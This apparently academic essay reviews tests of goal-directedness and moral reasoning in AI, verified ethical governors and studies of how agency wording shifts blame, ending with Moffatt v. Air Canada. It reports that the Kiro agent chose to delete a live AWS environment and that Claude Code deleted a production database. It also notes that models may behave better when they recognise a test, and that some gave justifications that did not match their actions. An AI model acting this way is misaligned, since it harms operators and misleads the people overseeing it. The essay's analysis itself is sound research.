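Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skills should let it reach 18 cm, and it reaches 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by making full use of them.

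Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities from small subtasks, such as measuring one block with a noisy instrument, and simulated how well it should do on the whole task. In spring 2025 they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer ones. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower from the measurements it already had. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

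The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests the score reflects something stable about them. But the method only measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may have taken fewer measurements because it was pursuing brevity instead, and this would appear in the score as a lack of goal-directedness.

Looking inside a model can help when its behaviour doesn't show what goals it has. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way through small mazes. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the exit every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Its behaviour doesn't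 show whether it had acquired a second goal or was distracted. The researchers also trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze that included the model's position and the exit. Its moves were broadly consistent with that map, so when it takes a wrong turn, it may still be trying to reach the exit but have the wrong map.

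These are real procedures, but a maze is very different from a hospital's booking system. Arghal and colleagues themselves write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Some researchers doubt that any such method could give a single answer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to reach it. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before testing for any of these properties.

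One observer might draw the thermostat's boundary around the dial, and another might include the heater. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, so the observer needs a rule for which goals are meaningful. Adaptation is just as ambiguous, because a program that gives different answers to different inputs adapts in one sense but follows one fixed rule throughout. On the source of an action, Kenton and colleagues accept that their method depends on which variables the experimenter puts in the causal model. Floridi and Sanders made a similar point with Menace, the matchbox machine that is an agent only for people who do not look inside.

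*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But a property that depends on perspective can still be measured. Speed depends on a frame of reference, and police can measure it because everyone agrees to measure it relative to the road. Similarly, if a standard fixed the boundary, the variables, the candidate goal and what counts as adaptation, two laboratories could test the same product and compare results.

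A test's purpose can give grounds for choosing a frame, though Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary. If the purpose is to decide who should correct a system, for example, the boundary should separate what the provider can change from what the customer can change. Their objection does apply to texts that don't specify a frame. The EU's new list of codes for notified bodies includes "Agentic AI" without defining it, so a provider could choose whichever frame suited its application.

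### The moral Turing test

A machine can pursue a goal very competently without any moral understanding. One proposed moral test for machines adapts the Turing test, in which judges hold a text conversation and try to tell a machine from a person. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a version limited to moral questions, which a machine would pass if the judges could not tell its answers from a human's.

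Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a variant of the Moral Turing Test with 299 American adults. The participants read moral evaluations by people and by the language model GPT-4, without knowing which were which, and rated GPT-4's as better on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. The researchers then asked the participants to pick out the computer's answers, and they did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed to pass as human, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

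That failure illustrates an objection that Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who work on human–robot interaction, had made in 2016. They argued that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morality. A machine can pass by deceiving the judges, or by producing the right words after poor reasoning. The test may also reward a machine for behaving worse than it could. If a rescue robot could assess a burning building much better than any firefighter, it would have to hide this to pass as human. Arnold and Scheutz wanted designers to build transparent reasoning processes that reliably indicate what the system will do, and to verify those processes.

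Thomas and Hussain (2023) add in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that the moral Turing test examines conversation, although morality is mainly about actions. An office assistant might explain the value of privacy well and then email a patient's file to the wrong person.

Even if a tester also observed actions, two systems could behave identically in a test although only one of them works anything out. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined an enormous lookup table that stores suitable replies for every likely conversation. No real computer could hold such a table, but the table could pass a Turing test by retrieving sentences.

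Another version replaces the ordinary judges with an expert. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" that compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), the machine passes if its choices are sufficiently similar. The test is workable once someone has chosen the ethicist and decided how similar is sufficient, but it verifies only agreement with that ethicist.

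### Proofs about ethical choices

Arnold and Scheutz prefer verification to imitation, and the counterpart in computer science is formal verification, which uses mathematical proofs. One common technique, model checking, explores every state that a model of the program can reach, including cases that testers might never think of.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied the technique to a robot with an "ethical governor", a separate component that reviews the robot's options. The governor simulates the probable outcome of each option, compares the outcomes using a set of safety and ethical rules, and discards the worse options. The researchers rewrote this component in a language that a model checker can analyse and verified that it chooses correctly.

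For example, a hospital robot might be carrying medicine when a patient steps into its path. It can continue, swerve into a trolley or stop. The designers have ranked injuring a person as the worst outcome, damaging equipment as the next worst and a late delivery as the least bad. The simulation predicts that continuing would injure the patient, swerving would damage the trolley and stopping would make the delivery late, so the governor should choose to stop. A model checker can prove that, for every combination of options and predicted outcomes in the model, the governor never selects an option when one with a better-ranked outcome is available.

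Dennis and Fisher extended this approach with Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster in a 2016 paper on ethical choices in autonomous systems. *Formal Raising* (2026) summarises their result as a proof that an agent selects the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy". The result depends entirely on that policy. If the designers of the hospital robot had ranked injuring a person as the least bad outcome, the same proof would show that the robot would run into the patient. *Formal Raising* proposes a system with a configurable order of priorities, which people would still have to choose.

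The proof also doesn't establish that the predictions are accurate. If a camera mistakes the patient for a curtain, the governor will choose the best option for a corridor with a curtain, even if that option is unsafe for the patient. Engineers have to test the camera and the simulation separately.

The technique has practical limits too. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* considers it unrealistic to formally verify a whole complex system, partly because some components are not made of explicit rules. It also expects systems that learn new ethical principles to be hard to verify. A large language model presents both problems, since its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. An engineer can put a small, verified governor between the model and the outside world, but the proof covers only the governor.

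Even so, this is the most exact evidence available for any claim that a machine follows moral rules. One could fairly call a verified governor an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. The accurate claim for a brochure would be that the robot always chooses the option that comes first in the hospital's published ranking, given the robot's sensor readings. The hospital could then dispute the ranking with the people who wrote it.

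### Acceptable answers and good reasons

Most moral tests of language models do not look at how a model reaches its answer. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgements. According to *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), a model that gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons is very unreliable in new or ambiguous situations.

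In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues separate moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains what they call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two more difficulties from the *Nature* paper: moral competence involves many considerations at once, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. The *Nature* paper calls competence probably "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale", as quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May works.

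Several groups have tried to test how models reason. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scores whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, links them to moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and notices when information is missing. On standard examples, which nearly spell out the moral problem, the models generally did better than people without training in philosophy. On new cases that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than those people. Real hospital cases are more like the new ones, because nobody highlights the important facts in a patient's notes.

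*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the explanations of 13 models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, in which the highest stages appeal to general principles. Nearly all the explanations were in those highest stages, regardless of the model's size or the dilemma, although most adults do not reason that way. Some models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. These results are a reason to discount the finding, mentioned earlier, that GPT-4 scored like a graduate student on a test of moral development. Such tests were designed for people, who do not usually learn the vocabulary of the highest stage without the reasoning.

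Other researchers think the criticism has gone too far. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared frontier models' guides for analysing moral cases with guides written by people. The models' guides contained 83% to 89% of the considerations in the human ones. This is good evidence that models can identify what matters in a case, and it suggests that some of the earlier pessimism was overstated. It is weaker evidence about why a model gives a particular answer, since a model could list all the right considerations and then ignore them.

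The more direct way to test a model's stated reason is to change the facts it cites. If a model recommends breaking a confidence because a child is in danger, the tester can remove the danger and see whether the recommendation changes, then restore the danger and change only the child's name. If the recommendation changes with the name but not with the danger, the stated reason was not the real one. A model that passes thousands of such tests has shown that its answers depend on the right facts, which is valuable. None of these evaluations shows whether the model also understands why those facts matter.

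According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the reasoning text that models write while they work is also becoming weaker evidence, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

### How many trials are enough

A buyer might reasonably not care about a system's reasons as long as it almost never does anything wrong. Testers can check whether wrong actions are that rare, but they need more trials than people tend to expect.

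Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A system that has passed *n* trials without a failure therefore has a failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

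| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

To verify that its robot makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 deliveries, the hospital needs about 30,000 deliveries without one. A single error raises the requirement to about 47,000. Many moral test sets contain only a few hundred or a few thousand cases, so even a perfect score would not rule out a failure rate too high for a hospital to accept.

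The value of running many trials also depends on how the tester selects them. A model that misunderstands one dilemma will probably fail most rewordings of it, so 30,000 rewordings of 100 dilemmas are not 30,000 independent trials. The cases must also be representative of ordinary use. Red teaming is a good way to discover failures, but its results do not give the failure rate in ordinary work.

Cases drawn from ordinary use may include few or no rare events. If a fire breaks out during one delivery in 50,000, a sample of 30,000 deliveries will more likely than not contain no fires. The hospital would then learn almost nothing from the overall limit about how the robot behaves in a fire, and would have to test that separately. An update can also invalidate the record, because the old trials tested a different program. And a system that can recognise a test might behave better in it than at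 work, which Arghal and colleagues mention as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone.

Testers have to define a failure before they can calculate a failure rate. This is easy for a collision, but for an "unethical decision" they need the same kind of ranking that the proof about the governor assumed. If two testers disagree about 1 case in 100, they cannot establish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

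### Whether anyone can verify human moral agency

Nobody can prove that a nurse acts for moral reasons either, so a defender of agency wording could say that critics hold machines to a standard no human has met.

People have grounds for trusting appearances in one another that they lack with machines, although the objection is right that hospitals do not examine their nurses' minds and that a nurse might be kind only to get a good reference. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether something is an agent requires evidence about both its behaviour and its architecture, meaning how it is built and works inside. The nurse has the same kind of brain as the patients, grew up among people and learned the word "cruel" partly by being hurt, so when the nurse gives a good moral reason, understanding is the obvious explanation. The same reason is weaker evidence of understanding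 when it comes from a language model, because the model learned from an enormous amount of human writing and would produce good moral reasons whether or not it understood them.

This doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding. A machine with a different architecture might have moral understanding that people fail to recognise, and better methods for reading a model's internal activity could eventually supply some of the missing evidence. It would be unfair to demand proof beyond all doubt from such a machine, since no human could provide it.

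Still, institutions that rely on people do not ask for that proof. A hospital checks a nurse's qualifications, supervises the first months and keeps records. The law presumes that an adult is responsible unless evidence, such as evidence of a severe mental illness, shows otherwise. If something goes wrong, the nurse can explain what happened, lose the licence to practise or pay compensation. These arrangements work even if philosophers never agree on what moral agency is, because they depend on someone who can answer for mistakes.

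The objection, if taken seriously, is therefore a reason to leave moral agency out of technical requirements for machines, just as the checks on nurses leave it out. If a supplier wrote that a care robot "makes ethical decisions", the hospital would have to accept a claim that no assessor could confirm. An assessor would also be unable to confirm a standard's claim that machines can never have moral understanding.

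## Whether the wording shifts blame

Critics of agency wording think readers take it at face value and blame developers less as a result. Psychologists can test whether people assign blame this way.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* gives the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident. People who think of the car as human-like may talk about its poor judgement, although the responsibility lies with the developers, the company or the operators. In the extreme case, companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

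### Four mechanisms

Responsibility can go missing in at least four ways, and wording plays a different part in each. The hiring software from earlier sections can illustrate all four.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines increasingly can't do either. Suppose the hiring software kept learning after it went on sale and began giving low ranks to applicants who had taken parental leave. If nobody at the software firm or the employer could have foreseen this, it might be unfair to blame any of them. The gap would exist even if everybody called the software a tool.

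An ethics sink depends on how people see the system. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, define it as a structure that lets responsibility dissipate, or more precisely as a responsibility gap that people overlook because they have mistaken something else for a moral agent. If the employer told rejected applicants that "the system has reviewed its decision", they might feel that somebody had answered for the rejection when nobody had.

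Schmitz and Bryson mainly discuss government offices, which hold officials to account partly by threatening penalties. Officials care about losing a promotion or a job. A program may also respond to incentives, but an operator can delete whatever made it respond. Floridi and Sanders had suggested modifying or deleting harmful programs. Schmitz and Bryson consider these ordinary security measures, and compare calling them a way of holding programs responsible to saying that we hold a fly responsible when we swat it.

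Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced the term "agency laundering" in 2019 for cases in which responsible people enlist a technology to do something and then let its involvement deter others from demanding an explanation. One of their examples is the use of algorithms to evaluate schoolteachers. In the hiring case, a manager might choose the rejection threshold and then answer every complaint with "the system decided". Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity looks like an attempt at agency laundering.

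A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. At the employer, the crumple zone could be a recruiter who approves 200 rankings an hour and loses their job when the discrimination comes to light.

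| Mechanism | Who seems responsible | Who should answer | Part played by agency wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody | Nobody, according to Matthias | None |
| Ethics sink | The system | People the organisation has failed to identify | Can cause the mistake |
| Agency laundering | The technology | Whoever enlisted it | A convenient excuse |
| Moral crumple zone | The nearest human | People with more control over the system | None, and wording that plays down the machine can make it worse |

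Critics of agency wording mainly describe ethics sinks and agency laundering. Changing the wording would not close a genuine responsibility gap, and it could make a crumple zone worse. If a standard replaced "the system decides" with "the operator decides", the recruiter would be easier to blame but would have no more control.

### Whether a gap exists at all

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a new responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technologies. Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when the gaps occur or why they would be so bad.

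Another reply to Matthias is that the software firm can be held responsible for selling the product, even if it can't be held responsible for each ranking. The firm may not have foreseen that its program would penalise parents, but it knew that the program would keep changing after the sale. It could have stopped the learning, tested each update or kept the product off the market. This reply is strongest when the risk was obvious and tests were available, and weaker when the firm did all the testing anyone could reasonably expect.

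Agency wording can do harm even if there is no responsibility gap. If someone is always responsible, a phrase that hides that person does more damage than it would if no one were responsible.

Schmitz and Bryson also think that responsibility can always be assigned in a bureaucracy. They argue that ethics sinks result from design decisions in the technology and in the institution that uses it. But they warn that beliefs about AI can be self-fulfilling. If officials believe that AI systems are unaccountable by nature, they may buy systems that don't keep the records needed for accountability. Wording that encourages this belief could therefore do harm before anything goes wrong, even if it doesn't change whom anyone blames.

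### The trap for roboticists

Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky argued in 2017 that researchers risk misleading the public when they describe machines as making ethical decisions. Their example was an experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield, who also worked on the verified "ethical governor" described earlier. In the experiment, a robot tried to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. It could save one, but when two approached the hole at once, it sometimes went back and forth until both fell in. The press called this an "ethical trap" for the robot.

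Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky replied that the trap was for roboticists. They accepted that computers make decisions in the sense of choosing between options, but thought an ethical decision must also be part of a process in which the agent develops ethical expertise. They concluded that suggesting the robot had made ethical decisions was misleading.

Their criterion is debatable. An adult who has stopped learning about ethics can still make an ethical decision, such as returning a lost wallet. But the warning does not depend on the criterion, because there was a simpler explanation for the robot's hesitation: the way its program compared the predicted outcomes.

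Agency wording could also draw blame to the developer, which is the opposite of what the critics predict. If a care robot sold as "ethical" injured a patient, the family could ask why the developer had promised something it could not show.

### The Kiro outage

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. It said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to a system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

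Amazon rejected this account and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that this was "not an AI autonomy issue". By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts.

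Medsker and Virmani see the engineer as a moral crumple zone. The agent chose to delete a live environment to fix a defect, and they object that Amazon never described that choice as a design failure. They have a point, since the permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment but not why it chose to. But their claim that no human could have prevented the outage is too strong. Narrower permissions or a second approval might well have prevented it, and Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

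The case doesn't fit the critics' account very well. Amazon makes and sells Kiro, so blaming the AI would have meant blaming its own product. Journalists wrote that Kiro "decided" to delete the environment, which drew attention to Kiro's developer. The phrase "user error" protected the product. The user was an Amazon engineer, so the company remained responsible to its customers either way. If another company's engineer had been using Kiro, the same phrase would have moved responsibility away from Amazon altogether.

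The dispute continued after later outages. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI.

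Calling software an agent does not always stop users from blaming themselves. Nolan also describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost a website's live database while using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete. Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it make the changes from start to finish.

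### Agents in sentences about people

The best-known experiments on wording and blame are about people. The psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky asked participants to read about a fire that started when a Mrs Smith reached for a napkin. Some read that she "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", and others that "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more towards the damage. Mirjana Tonković and colleagues replicated this in a preregistered study in 2022.

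This is good evidence that grammar can affect blame, but the experiment compared a sentence that makes a person the agent with one that does not. "The system rejected the applicant" differs from both because it names the wrong agent. Other researchers have tested sentences closer to this one, in which a thing is the subject of an active verb. For example, readers held radon gas more responsible for harm when it was the subject of such sentences.

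The candle experiment also suggests that removing the machine from a sentence is not enough. "The applicant was rejected" doesn't attribute agency to software, but it also leaves out the employer. If the aim is to show the employer's role, the sentence has to name the employer.

### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

Petersen and Almor (2025) directly tested agency wording about AI in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina and kept 122 after excluding those who did not finish or could not recall the main details.

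Each participant read a short story about Dr. A.I., a language model that gave dangerous advice about treating a cold. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." In both versions, several people were hospitalized, one died, and the families were preparing to sue the company that made the model. Participants then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, on a scale up to 100. They also rated their own experience with AI.

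| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Readers of the agent version held the company slightly more responsible, by 2.8 points on average. Critics had predicted the opposite, but chance could easily produce a gap of this size in such a small group.

Similar averages can still hide an effect. Suppose a phrase raises the ratings of half the participants by ten points and lowers those of the other half by ten. The average stays the same, although the phrase has affected everybody. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the wording depends on something about the reader.

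Petersen and Almor tested whether the effect of the agent wording depended on participants' experience with AI. Many participants had chosen ratings of exactly 0, 50 or 100, which makes averages a poor summary, so the researchers used a regression that relies on the order of the ratings. Participants with less AI experience held the AI more responsible overall. The agent wording led less experienced participants to hold the AI even more responsible, but did not have this effect on more experienced participants (p = 0.032 for the interaction).

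Petersen and Almor report that the agent wording lowered the responsibility participants assigned to the company (p = 0.036), and that the effect was stronger among experienced participants (p = 0.015). They conclude that the wording led participants to hold the company less responsible regardless of experience.

The reported statistics do not support the conclusion that experience strengthened the effect of the wording. The effect is negative (z = −2.01), but its interaction with experience is positive (z = 2.42). Because the signs are opposite, the effect shrinks as experience grows, and may reverse.

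A plausible explanation is that both regressions report the effect of the instrument version relative to the agent version. The signs in the regression for the AI's responsibility make sense only if read this way. If the same is true of the regression for the company, the least experienced participants held the company more responsible after reading the agent version, and only the more experienced held it less responsible. That would fit the averages, because half the participants rated their experience at 10 or below.

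Even the interactions are tentative. The study measured responsibility for three parties, and a common correction for three tests lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. The result for the AI would miss that threshold, and the interaction for the company would just meet it. Petersen and Almor also did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed. They argue that 122 were enough because the estimated effect had stopped changing much.

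The two stories also differ in more than the subject of the verb. The agent version refers to what Dr. A.I. "knew" about its users, while the instrument version refers to "the company's data". The second phrase reminds readers that a company is involved, which could by itself affect their ratings.

The experiment therefore justifies a larger one with several stories, but it doesn't establish that agency wording makes people hold companies less responsible.

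### Later results and null results

Petersen's doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), continued this work with judgement tasks and eye tracking. Agentive wording could increase the responsibility that readers assigned to AI for both good and bad outcomes. It also helped them process sentences that paired an AI with a verb normally used for living things. This suggests that the wording can affect readers without their noticing. But readers who give an AI more credit for a success will not necessarily excuse its developer after a failure.

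The dissertation found a higher risk of anthropomorphism among readers who already held anthropomorphic beliefs. In the "Dr. A.I." experiment, however, a questionnaire about such beliefs did not help predict the ratings. It is still unclear which readers are most susceptible.

In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, a study from Vanderbilt University, participants read about an adviser on a healthcare platform whose incorrect medical advice cost a user money. The adviser was a human, an AI described in human terms, or an AI described in mechanical terms. Participants blamed the human less than the AI, but the wording used to describe the AI made no significant difference to how much responsibility they assigned or to their trust.

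The same study partly supports the critics. Participants who attributed deeper human-like qualities to the adviser tended to blame the platform less. Perhaps blame depends on a person's general picture of AI, which a few words in one story are too weak to change. But the finding is a correlation, and people who see machines as human-like may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they blame.

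Research on robots is inconsistent too. As Petersen and Almor recount, Tobias Kopp and colleagues found in 2022 that factory workers saw a robot as more human-like after reading that "Paul" waits patiently during the lunch break than after reading that "UR-5" switches to idle mode. The team failed to replicate this with technology students in 2023. The students' experience with robots might explain the difference, but the two studies also used somewhat different methods.

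### What the system does

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, changed what the AI did in the story rather than the verbs used to describe it. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. British and American participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

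In one experiment, participants read one of three versions:

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The premise that the agency in question matters for responsibility seems to be true as a description of how people assign blame, even for operational autonomy. Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the harmful means itself, although the stories did not establish that it had any moral understanding. Whether the AI also chose the goal made little difference, so more autonomy did not always lead to more blame.

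Something other than autonomy could explain the user's lower rating. In the first version the user is a criminal who orders a theft, and in the second the user makes an innocent request. People would probably blame the second user less even if a human accountant took the AI's place.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles. A human who hacked the banks on an AI's detailed instructions received a blame rating of about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that followed the same instructions from a human. People apparently expect a human, more than a machine, to refuse such an order. So they do blame machines, but not as they would blame a moral agent for the same act.

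The experiment most relevant to developers added the company that built the AI to the scenario. The company had either discovered that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, or skipped the security tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. These participants could therefore blame both the AI and its developer, which counts against the idea that assigning responsibility to the system must reduce the responsibility people assign to the developer.

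But the stories stated exactly what the developer had done wrong. A news report that an AI agent "decided to hack a bank" might not mention security tests, and readers can't blame a company for an omission they don't know about. Leaving out information about people could matter more than which verb describes the machine.

Another result suggests that the way an AI is described does affect blame. When the AI chose to hack, the user's average blame was about 50 if the story presented the AI as one system, but only 28 if it presented a language model and a separate tool that carried out the model's plan. The user made the same request in both stories. Participants seem to have spread responsibility over the additional parts. A company could therefore reduce the blame on a user, perhaps unintentionally, by describing its product as a team of agents. But the two figures come from separate experiments,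 so differences between the groups of participants may explain part of the gap.

### Where blame goes when the AI cannot take it

In most of these studies, participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could give high ratings to everyone. A jury that divides fault into percentages has to give one party less if it gives another more. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* with 199 American mock jurors, who each judged two stories about harm involving generative AI.

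The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, its share of the blame shifted to the user or the victim rather than to the company, as critics of agency wording might hope. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". In one story, criminals or pranksters could fake a kidnapping because the victim's family had posted videos that could be used to clone a voice and a family member had not checked whether the call was genuine. Some American states still deny compensation to a victim who bears even a small part of the fault.

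The range from 27% to 73% is wide because there are different ways to calculate leakage. Suppose a juror first assigns 40% of the blame to the AI, 40% to the company and 20% to the user, and then 60% to the company and 40% to the user. Half of the AI's share has gone to the user. But keeping the original two-to-one ratio between the company and the user would have given the user 33%, so on that calculation only the remaining seven points need explaining.

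The experiment did not vary the wording, so it can't show that agency language led jurors to blame the AI. The first form also listed the AI as a party that could be at fault, which may have encouraged some jurors to assign it a share. The experiment does show that removing the AI from the list does not automatically return responsibility to the company. A standard that only banned agency wording could also fail to do so.

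People also blame algorithms without prompting from researchers. *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems* (Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2023) analysed tweets about real events, including fatal accidents involving self-driving cars and the algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades. It compared these with tweets about similar events that did not involve AI. In the whole sample, 28% of the blame went to algorithms, 13% to companies and 12% to governments.

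Such tweets show whom people name, but people may want to hold someone else to account. A student who wrote that the grading algorithm was unfair might have expected the exam regulator to correct the grade. Franklin and colleagues also did not test whether news reports with more agency wording led to more tweets blaming the algorithm.

### Who took part

The participants in these studies were mostly students, factory workers, paid volunteers from online panels and Twitter users. The mock jurors are a reasonable stand-in for real American jurors, who are also members of the public. None of the studies tested judges, auditors or engineers reading a technical standard.

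Someone who reads a paragraph about Dr. A.I. has to form an impression from a few facts, while an auditor has definitions, a list of duties and time to work out who must do what. If a clause about an autonomous system also says that the provider must test it, the auditor has little reason to conclude that nobody is responsible for testing. Professional knowledge may also keep auditors from being misled by loose wording, but the "Dr. A.I." experiment can't settle this, because its "experienced" participants were mainly first- and second-year students who rated their experience a little higher than their classmates did.

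Careful reading doesn't help much when the text is ambiguous. The IEEE's guideline, for instance, says that "the system or its designer" should consult users about changes to a robot's norms. Researchers could give auditors this clause and a version that names only the designer, describe a care robot that still follows outdated norms, and ask whom they would require to update those norms. If the first version led more auditors to name the robot, or nobody, that would be direct evidence that the wording of a standard shifts responsibility.

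## Whether the wording shifts legal liability

When students or mock jurors blame a machine, no money is at stake. A court can't make a machine pay, so the victim would get nothing if a judge held only the system responsible. If the critics' fourth premise holds in law, we would expect a company to owe less once someone has described its system as having acted.

### Autonomy as a defence

The best-known attempt at such a defence is Air Canada's, although the airline probably never used the words that made it famous. In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that they could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles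 small claims in British Columbia.

The description of Air Canada's chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" is the tribunal's paraphrase of the airline's position, though press reports attributed the words to the airline. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) introduced them with "In effect, Air Canada suggests". As Rivers summarised it, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, this argument would also excuse Air Canada from liability for what its human staff tell customers, so it does not depend on the chatbot being autonomous. The case is therefore weaker evidence of agency laundering than the quotation makes it seem.

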